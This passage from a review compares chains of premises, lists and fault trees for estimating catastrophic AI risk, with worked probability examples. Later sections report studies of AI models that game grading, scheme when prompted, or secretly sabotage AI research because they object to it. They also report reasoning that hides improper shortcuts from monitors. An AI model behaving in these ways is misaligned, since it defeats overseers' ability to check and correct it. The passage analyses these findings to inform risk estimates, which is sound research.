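Baum and colleagues got about 25% by using their own weights for the two positions and assuming that the other three conditions were certain to hold. They warned that the result was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. They also made the estimates "with little effort". The 25% is therefore an example of how to use the tree and shouldn't be quoted as a forecast.

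Giving Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight on every condition produces 26%. But this treats their three disagreements as independent, so that Bostrom might be right about one and Goertzel about the next. If one of them is right about all three, with a 50% chance for each, the answer is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%. Even when a tree contains no common causes, one person's estimates can all be right or wrong together because they come from the same way of thinking.

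Baum and colleagues also describe a safeguard, cutting an AI off from the outside world, that should make containment less likely to fail. But it could also give the AI fewer chances to learn what humans value, which would make unsafe goals more likely. An analyst who changed only the estimate for containment failure would overestimate the safeguard's benefit.

### Maps of the whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to cover more of the subject. Davidmanheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced it as an attempt to map how the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk relate, and to turn the map into software that could use probabilities. The map includes different paths to advanced AI, how quickly AI might improve, and whether safety research is likely to work.

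The project's model avoids one kind of double counting by treating two groups of catastrophes as mutually exclusive. In the first, a single project or coalition becomes powerful enough to impose its will on everyone else. The second covers gradual loss of control to many AI systems, and applies only if nobody has gained that much power. The team acknowledged that the distinction is less clear-cut in reality.

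Experts were supposed to supply the numbers later. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes software that can take probability estimates, but the paper's main product is the map.

Building such models by hand is slow. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments into *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that show which events depend on which, with conditional probabilities attached. He reports that the system can convert Carlsmith's argument in minutes instead of weeks, though he calls the extraction imperfect and the testing preliminary. The numbers in such a network come from the original text, so converting an argument doesn't make its estimates more reliable. But it can show where two authors have put the same cause in different places.

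### Probabilistic risk assessment since 2025

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to work out how a system could fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the traditional version doesn't fit AI very well. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and cables, look up how often each one breaks, and combine the results, but nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way nobody anticipated.

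Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the abilities that would enable them. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a software tool combines their estimates into a report card. The method comes as a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, so the numbers depend on who fills it in and which AI system they assess.

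*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closer to exact numbers. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the method, analysts choose representative attack scenarios and estimate how often someone attempts each attack, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm it does. They use past data to estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much AI adds. For example, if criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $32 million.

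Expected damage is easier to add across scenarios than the probability of a catastrophe. The sum is correct even if the attacks tend to happen together, as long as analysts count the damage from each attack only once. But they can't infer from the total how likely a single enormous disaster is, because a 1% chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected damage as a certain loss of $10 million.

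Most current models of AI risk assume that their parts are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, says this assumption is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the steps of a cyberattack become easier together. Treating the steps as independent underestimates the chance of completing all of them. Correcting this takes a lot of work because the number of parameter pairs grows quickly. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45.

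Bayesian networks can represent these connections, but the standard kind can't contain loops. This makes AI races hard to model, because one company's haste makes its rivals hurry, which puts more pressure on the first company. Analysts can represent the loop by repeating the network for each year or month, but they then need many more estimates.

Missing scenarios are harder to deal with, because a fault tree can prevent double counting but can't include catastrophes that its makers haven't thought of. Some participants in the workshop thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025) likewise argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI systems.

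### Why one formula won't do

The most recent of these frameworks, published by Sienicki and Sienicki in October 2026, gives no numerical estimates of the risk. They describe the dangers in terms of factors such as an AI system's capability, its autonomy, its access to the outside world and the weakness of the safeguards around it. They reject measuring the risk by scoring each factor from 0 to 1 and multiplying the scores, because a zero for any factor would make the whole risk zero. For instance, a system with no autonomy acts only when someone asks it to, but it could still help a terrorist.

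Sienicki and Sienicki use different factors for different pathways. Autonomy and strategic skill matter when a misaligned system acts by itself. For misuse, they replace these with the severity of the human's harmful purpose. Competitive pressure is a factor in one pathway, but it can also weaken the safeguards that matter in all of them. They say that the pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor independent, but they don't specify how to combine the pathways and use a symbol in place of a formula.

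They have no objection to the product rule for probabilities, and use it to separate a catastrophe from its permanent consequences:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss | catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

"Permanent loss" here means human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment, for example through a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to permanent loss. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. The total chance of permanent loss is then 2% (10% × 20%) plus 1%, or 3%. The two figures can be added because the cases they cover don't overlap.

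The three kinds of permanent loss can overlap. AI systems might permanently take power from humanity and later cause its extinction, so adding separate probabilities for disempowerment and extinction would count that future twice. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this by asking for the probability of at least one of the three.

The formula can also prevent a misleading comparison. Suppose a new safety measure cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered. The remaining catastrophes are worse on average, so the chance that one leads to permanent loss might rise from 20% to 40%. The total risk has still fallen from 3% to 2.6%, though someone who looked only at the rise from 20% to 40% would think the measure had increased the risk.

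However, the formula doesn't solve the problem of the company that skipped its tests. P(catastrophe) includes that catastrophe, and anyone who estimates P(catastrophe) by adding up the probabilities of the pathways will still count it several times.

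## Which form helps more in setting priorities

A foundation that can fund only one programme needs to know how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost. A premise chain helps to estimate the reduction, because cutting the probability of any premise cuts the total risk in the same proportion. Halving Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty, or for any other premise, lowers his total from 5.1% to 2.6%. The best premise to work on is therefore the one whose probability can be cut by a given proportion at the lowest cost.

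### Acting on one premise

Lowering a premise's probability by ten percentage points removes a larger share of the risk when the premise starts out less likely. The cut removes a quarter of the risk if the premise started at 40%, but only about a tenth if it started at 95%. The table applies a ten-point cut to each of Carlsmith's premises in turn and leaves the other five unchanged.

| Premise | Original figure | After the cut | New total | Share of the risk removed |
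|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 55% | 4.3% | 15% |
| Incentives | 80% | 70% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 30% | 3.9% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 55% | 4.3% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 3.9% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 4.6% | 11% |

This makes alignment difficulty and disempowerment look like the best targets, but only if lowering the probability of any premise by ten percentage points costs the same. If $50 million would lower the probability of high-impact failures by ten points but that of alignment difficulty by only three, the money should go to preventing high-impact failures, which would remove 15% of the risk instead of 7.5%.

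Some premises are also hard to change in a useful way. A moratorium that pushed powerful AI past 2070 would lower the figure for timelines, and so Carlsmith's total, but the same catastrophe might happen in 2080. The delay would reduce the danger only if people used the time well. The last premise, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, is largely an ethical judgement. If a funder changed her mind about it, her estimate of the risk would change, but the world would be no safer.

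A programme can also affect more than one premise. Suppose new alignment methods lower the probability of the alignment difficulty premise from 40% to 30% but also reassure companies, which then deploy more systems with less checking. If this raised the probability of high-impact failures from 65% to 80%, the overall probability would be 4.7%, and most of the benefit would be gone.

The value of a programme also depends on what other people are doing. If one programme halves the probability of Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty, his total falls by 2.6 percentage points. If another then halves the probability of disempowerment, the total falls by only 1.3 points, because less risk remains. Neither programme reduces the risk from routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. If misuse and other causes added another 5 percentage points, halving the risk in Carlsmith's chain would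 remove only about a quarter of the total risk.

### Acting on one item of a list

Lists help divide up the work. Hendrycks and colleagues match each category with remedies that different people can carry out. A health ministry can improve biosecurity without knowing anything about alignment, diplomats can negotiate over autonomous weapons, and companies can protect their models from theft. Someone who had only Carlsmith's chain might give all the money to alignment research and overlook engineered pandemics.

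A foundation can't decide which risks to spend money on from a list without numbers. Suppose it can spend $100 million either on eliminating a route to catastrophe that has a 1% chance or on reducing the chance of another from 10% to 8%. The second option removes two percentage points of risk, twice as much as the first, although eliminating a risk sounds better. The foundation therefore needs to know how likely each route is and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. It also needs to consider severity if, for example, one route would kill a million people and the other would kill everyone.

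Even complete success on one item may not achieve much. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each give an 18.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. Eliminating one of them leaves 14.3%:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

In a chain, by contrast, making any one premise impossible prevents catastrophe by that route. People who think in chains may therefore look for one decisive safeguard, while people who think in lists expect to need several.

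Acting on a shared cause can reduce risk more than eliminating one route. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race between AI developers. Each of the four routes has a 7.5% chance of leading to catastrophe during a race and a 2.5% chance otherwise. The average is still 5% per route, and the overall risk is about 18.2%. Preventing the race would lower it to 9.6%, a bigger reduction than eliminating any one route would achieve. The benefit of acting on a shared cause is easier to see in a fault tree than in a list that gives "AI race" its own entry.

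### Why official documents use lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include harm to the labour market and to human autonomy.

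Their executive summary doesn't rank these eight risks or give a probability for any of them, but it describes the evidence. It reports, for example, that criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks, while the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control. This is useful, but a risk can be well documented without being likely to cause a catastrophe. A government that dealt with the best-documented risks first would put online fraud well ahead of loss of control, even if loss of control were more dangerous.

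The report probably takes the form of a list because its contributors could agree on a list of risks much more easily than on a set of probabilities. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the report makes no policy recommendations. According to the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts thought that further risks were decades away, while others thought AI could severely endanger public safety within a few years.

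Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Governments can use a list to decide what to watch for, but when to act depends on how likely and how severe each risk is. Bengio and colleagues say that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions respond in proportion to both, but the institutions will have to get the probabilities from a source other than the list.

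The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily, uses a list as a minimum standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive use in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

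Besides the four risks the code names, companies must look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the four as requiring particular attention, so the code gives them priority over the rest. But it doesn't rank the four or include estimates of how likely they are. Each company has to judge the likelihood and severity of the risks from its own model, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they aren't.

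Requiring every company to consider the same four risks is a sensible use of a list, since it stops executives from ignoring loss of control because they find it far-fetched. A model that designs proteins and a model that writes software pose different dangers, so a single set of probabilities wouldn't suit both. But if each company makes its own estimates, two companies with similar models could reach very different conclusions. A company that looked at each risk separately could also accept too much risk in total, since four risks of 1% each can add up to 4%.

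### An argument against racing

Listing several risks can change the advice even without probabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. Supporters of racing often accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but they argue that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the work.

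Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that misalignment is only one of five credible dangers, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

1. Misaligned AGI takes power from humanity.
2. Whoever controls an aligned AGI uses it to dominate the world.
3. A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until it collapses.
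5. Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, each of which does what its users want, until humans have lost control.

Solving alignment removes only the first danger. Aligned AI might help with the others, but addressing them also requires treaties, laws and changes in institutions, and a race leaves less time for these. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

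Some invented numbers show how this could reverse a policy. Suppose that each of the five dangers has a 5% chance without a race and a 7% chance with one, and that they are independent. Without a race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%, even if nobody solves alignment. With a race, it is about 25% even if alignment research succeeds completely, because four dangers remain:

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.252

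Someone who considered only misalignment would think the race had reduced the risk from 5% to zero.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, without giving probabilities, that the five dangers depend on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. They acknowledge that all five assume large advances in AI, but people who want to race for AGI assume that too. They note that some of the dangers may be negatively related. Learning that AI is easy to align, for example, could make misuse more likely, because the people in charge would have more reliable tools.

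The list supports the claim that alignment isn't enough, as long as at least one of the other dangers is substantial. It doesn't establish that a country should refuse to race, because losing to a hostile rival could also be terrible. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, a country initially gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races. To reflect the dangers of a race, they reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Each country still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races and 4 instead of 3 if its rival doesn't.

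They therefore need a further argument, that a country can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence. If one country's restraint makes the other's much more likely, the realistic choice may be between payoffs of 3 and 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention, but set aside, the possibility that a race is more dangerous than domination by a rival. The payoff when both race should then be below 0, and racing would no longer be the better choice against a rival who races.

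### A policy for each survival story

Cappelen and colleagues draw different advice from each of their four survival stories. If technical barriers will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, nobody needs to prevent it from destroying humanity, and safety researchers should work on problems such as misinformation. If survival depends on oversight, researchers should build tools to detect and disable misaligned systems.

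Alignment calls for technical research, but Cappelen and colleagues also suggest treating AI systems well and perhaps giving them rights. An AI system that is indifferent to humans might be more willing to live alongside people who cooperate with it than alongside people who try to dominate it. Cappelen and colleagues even see a case for investing in space travel, since access to more resources would give people and AI systems less reason to fight over them.

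Cappelen and colleagues advise people who think a ban on dangerous AI research is the best hope to prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for one, which they call *accident leveraging*. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Supporters of a ban may also prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to licensing systems beforehand, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accidents that would lead to a ban.

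This doesn't mean people should let accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues say that preventing a particular accident avoids its direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But the example shows that a measure can strengthen one safeguard while weakening another.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile can depend on a person's other estimates. Suppose a new monitoring tool makes oversight ten percentage points more likely to work but makes a ban ten points less likely by preventing alarming accidents. Two of the imaginary people in Cappelen and colleagues' paper would disagree about whether to use it.

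| | Chance of a ban | Chance that oversight works | Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alignment fan" | 20%, falling to 10% | 40%, rising to 50% | 21.6% | 20.3% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 30%, falling to 20% | 10%, rising to 20% | 47.9% | 48.6% |

The tool slightly reduces the risk under the alignment fan's probabilities and slightly increases it under the cultural plateau fan's. Both people accept the same four stories and agree about what the tool does, so they need the probabilities as well as the list of stories to settle the question. Cappelen and colleagues similarly write that the best strategy depends on how likely each story is and how much people can change that likelihood.

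### When nobody is sure of the premises

A chain can also help people decide what to study. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates examined what happens to Carlsmith's argument when each premise has a wide range of plausible values. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to test its own estimates of AI risk.

Bates adapted the premises to the contest's question by assuming that people build AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a premise to exclude cases where someone deliberately tells an AI system to wipe out humanity. He then collected estimates from 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. Of these readers, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. A computer picked one person's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.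 Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

Combining the answers to each premise into a single typical figure and multiplying these figures gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. But just over half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Their ordinary average was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was their *geometric mean of odds*, which is calculated by converting the probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Very small probabilities lower this average much more than they lower an ordinary one.

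A simpler example shows why the average and the typical result differ. Suppose a chain has two premises, and for each one half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Picking an answer to each premise at random gives four equally likely products, which are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but three of the four are below 10%. One low answer makes the product small however high the other answer is, because the product can't be higher than the lower of the two.

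In this example, the average is the same 25% that someone would get by giving each premise 50%. Uncertainty has spread the results out without lowering the overall probability. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 3% and a 50% chance that it is 33%, then the risk is 18%, and that is the number to use when deciding how much to pay for a safeguard that works equally well in either case. A commenter on Bates's essay found a simple way to check the 1.6%. The simulations gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.7%:

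0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 0.027

The ordinary average is therefore a better estimate of the total than 1.6%. Bates said he cared more about the spread of results than about any single figure, and research priorities depend on the spread. He compared the situation to living in a house that might have faulty wiring. Suppose a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. An owner who doesn't know which kind she has might put her risk at 10% and buy expensive insurance. But she would do better to find out who did the wiring, because she should replace it at once if the bad electrician did it and can stop worrying if he didn't.

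Bates wanted funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. He thought a high risk could justify giving up some of AI's economic benefits, while people could treat a low one more like the risk of a natural pandemic. His most useful question was whether people could contain a misaligned AI system that had gained access to important resources. His experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the other respondents gave roughly even odds. This disagreement accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' overall risk estimates. The question corresponds to Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment, on which his reviewers also disagreed widely.

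The premise that most deserves research may not be the one that people can change most cheaply. A study of containment could be valuable even if it didn't make any AI system easier to contain, because it could help funders choose better between the available programmes. But it would help only if it produced an answer before it was too late to act.

Some evidence from another field suggests that explicit models can help people agree on what to do. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which recommends using probability distributions with Carlsmith's premises, describes a dispute over California's old offshore oil platforms. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. But that problem was easier than AI risk because engineers already knew a lot about removing oil platforms.

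Bates's results also depend on mixing different people's answers, which hides any tendency for one person to be optimistic or pessimistic about every premise. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise raised the geometric mean more, to about 7%, so much of the apparent safety came from a few very low answers.

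The spread of answers may not show how much research could discover. One person might say 50% because she thinks alignment is either trivial or hopeless, and another because he thinks success will depend on luck. Research could reduce her uncertainty much more than his, but the survey would record the same answer for both.

Erik Jenner objected mainly that Bates had tested only Carlsmith's highly conjunctive model. He expected the same procedure to produce much higher risk estimates with a disjunctive model, and he thought those estimates would probably be too high.

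The two-premise example shows how much the structure matters. If both premises are instead required for survival, and people again answer 10% or 90% for each, the four results for the risk of catastrophe are 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%, with an average of 75%. A funder who saw only this version would conclude that we probably live in a high-risk world, because three of the four results are above 90%. Jenner suggested using several models and weighting each by how plausible people find it. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the structure was important, but said that dealing with it properly would take another essay.

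## Which form responds better to new evidence

Someone who relies on a premise chain can identify the premise a new result bears on, update its probability and multiply the chain's probabilities again. Under *Bayes' rule*, the premise's new odds are its old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the result would be if the premise were true than if it were false.

Suppose that an experiment produces a result that is twice as likely if alignment is much harder than if it isn't. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40%, which is odds of 40 to 60. Doubling the odds gives 80 to 60, or 57%. If the result has no bearing on the other premises, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.3%:

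0.65 × 0.80 × 0.57 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.073

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline partly to remind himself that he and many of his readers should live to see his claims confirmed or falsified.

A category list has no rule like this. New evidence can add an entry or make one more or less credible, but the list doesn't determine how much the total probability should change. Even probabilities for each entry may not be enough. Suppose four categories each have a 5% chance, and the total is 15% after allowing for overlaps. If new evidence raises one category to 10%, the total might rise to 20%, or it might stay at 15% because the extra catastrophes in that category were already counted under another. A fault tree can be used to work out which, but most lists don't have one.

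### Treating two premises as settled

AI has improved a great deal since Carlsmith chose his numbers. Suppose someone concludes that APS systems, the powerful planning systems in his argument, will certainly be feasible by 2070, and that there will certainly be strong incentives to build them. The first two premises then have a probability of 100%, and the total nearly doubles:

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

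She doesn't have to change the other four probabilities, because they were already conditional on the first two premises being true. She has only ruled out the 48% of possible futures in which at least one of those premises was false.

This calculation is too simple, because evidence about AI agents also tells her when APS systems are likely to arrive and how they will probably work. Suppose that Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty was an average of two cases. If APS systems arrive early, researchers have less time to prepare and the figure is 55%. If they arrive late, it is 30%. With a 40% chance of an early arrival, the average is 40%:

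0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.40

If she learns that the systems will arrive early, she should raise her probability for alignment difficulty to 55%. But she may also learn that they will be built from language models, which understand instructions much better than the systems many people used to worry about. If that persuaded her to lower the probability to 20%, her total would be slightly below Carlsmith's original one.

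| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Timelines certain | 7.9% |
| Timelines and incentives certain | 9.9% |
| Both certain, alignment difficulty 55% | 13.6% |
| Both certain, alignment difficulty 20% | 4.9% |

Carlsmith noted that timelines also affect how much we can learn from present-day systems. Tests of today's models are much more informative about the later premises if APS systems are a few years away than if they are decades away, because systems built decades from now may have little in common with today's models.

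### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results in November. The time horizon on mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

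This is evidence for Carlsmith's timelines premise. The models did worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. But an APS system only has to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, so weakness at other tasks doesn't count much against the premise.

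*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move METR's time horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At METR's rate of progress, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size hardly matters to a premise about 2070.

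Because the deadline is so distant, some important news also barely changes the probability of the timelines premise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts after METR estimated, earlier in November, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. They forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. Both dates are well before 2070, so the change hardly affects Carlsmith's first premise. Someone who thinks an earlier arrival is more dangerous has to raise the probabilities of the later premises instead.

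In its own research, however, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the overall AI development process, although AI was automating some parts of it.

METR's finding doesn't belong under any single heading on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, because more capable AI could help terrorists, intensify an AI race and make rogue systems harder to stop. A reader should probably raise their estimates of several risks together, but the list gives no way to decide by how much.

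### Tests for sabotage

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes Google's safety tests of a new model. The model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Both findings bear on Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and on the rogue AI category in a list of risks.

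The absence of sabotage is reassuring, but Google could have got the same result even if alignment will be very difficult for more powerful systems. Suppose that the result had an 80% chance if alignment will be much harder and a 95% chance if it won't. Alignment difficulty should then fall from 40% to 36%:

(0.4 × 0.80) / (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.36

Carlsmith's total would fall only from 5.1% to 4.6%. The attempts to game grading would offset some of that drop, because they show a system pursuing a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

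Tests of earlier Gemini models had mixed results. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two other models schemed only when the researchers added prompts that gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave Gemini models an incentive for sabotage. Many of these cases came from "overeagerness", such as excessive role-playing, which is less worrying than a stable desire for power. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes transcripts in which models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. A model's behaviour evidently depends a lot on the situation, so one set of tests that finds no misbehaviour shouldn't change estimates of alignment difficulty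 very much.

Trusting what a model writes about its own reasoning can also be a mistake. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's analysis of a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The reasoning omitted 11.2% of the model's improper shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while mentions of them became 61% less common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a chain of premises, this finding should make people less confident in other evidence about alignment, which could mean reversing part of an earlier update.

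### Software vulnerabilities

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, and this share has stayed roughly constant. If it stays the same while the number of published vulnerabilities rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number exploited will roughly double, from about 670 to about 1,400.

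Other counts give different results. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published vulnerabilities in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose by 37%. The researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. But Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google count in which exploitations grew by almost 100%.

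On a list, the surge belongs under malicious use, where Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks. It is less clear whether the surge should raise or lower the estimated risk, because criminals can use AI to find flaws, but companies can also fix flaws that AI finds before criminals exploit them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them.

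Carlsmith's chain leaves out misuse, so the surge affects its estimate only indirectly. A misaligned system that could find new flaws might be harder to contain, which would raise the probability of disempowerment, while better-protected computers would lower it. Someone who followed AI risk only through this chain could miss a large increase in cyberattacks, because the chain's final probability might not change.

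### When a theory fails

A philosophical objection can also change the probability of a premise. Many arguments for AI risk depend on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would seek it. Several researchers have tried to support this idea with mathematical theorems. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for example, a superintelligent agent allocates resources among the regions of a universe. If it doesn't care about a region, it prefers to take that region's resources whenever they would serve its goals better elsewhere, even if humans live there.

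In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems don't justify the fear of catastrophe. An agent may not seek power even if power would help it, and an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

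He has several more specific complaints:

- Some theorems show only that agents will keep their options open or avoid being switched off.
- Many assume almost nothing about the designers, so they don't tell us what will happen when people choose an AI system's goals carefully.
- The models often describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but have simple minds and little moral understanding.
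- Designers could easily fix some of the threats.

Thorstad aims his criticism at two of Carlsmith's premises, alignment difficulty and the claim that misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. A reader who halved both would cut Carlsmith's total to a quarter of its original value, or 1.3%. In a list, the same criticism affects only the rogue AI category. Suppose there are four independent categories with a 5% chance each, which makes a total of 18.5%. Cutting rogue AIs to a quarter of their original probability lowers the total to 15.3%:

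1 − 0.95³ × 0.9875 ≈ 0.153

The chain's total falls by three quarters, but the list's falls by only about a sixth because most of the list isn't about power-seeking. Someone who used the chain's 1.3% as an estimate of all AI risk would be overreacting to Thorstad's criticism.

Halving the probabilities of the premises may be too much anyway. A flaw in an argument for a premise removes a reason to believe the premise without giving a reason to think it false. Carlsmith also said he was trying not to rely on models in which agents maximise a mathematical measure of value, so the failure of theorems about such agents shouldn't change his probabilities much.

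Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also criticises the informal arguments, which are more relevant to Carlsmith. One worry is that an AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours so that it could test treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this goal, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds, which is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by their instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do when working independently. Tests in which models can commit sabotage are more informative about that.

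Thorstad also matches other people's objections to premises in the chain. Doubts about whether powerful AI is technically possible count against the first premise, and the view that a future without humans might not be bad counts against the last. This makes it easier to see which objections would still matter if someone answered his own.

### Lists that only grow

MIT's AI Risk Repository has gained hundreds of entries since December 2024, but this doesn't mean that AI has become more dangerous. People who compile risk lists add an entry when somebody describes a credible danger, and they have less reason to remove one later. If a list includes every danger that nobody has ruled out, a danger would stay on it even after evidence cut its probability from 5% to 0.01%. The repository catalogues published frameworks, so an entry would still accurately record what was published if later evidence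 showed that the danger was small.

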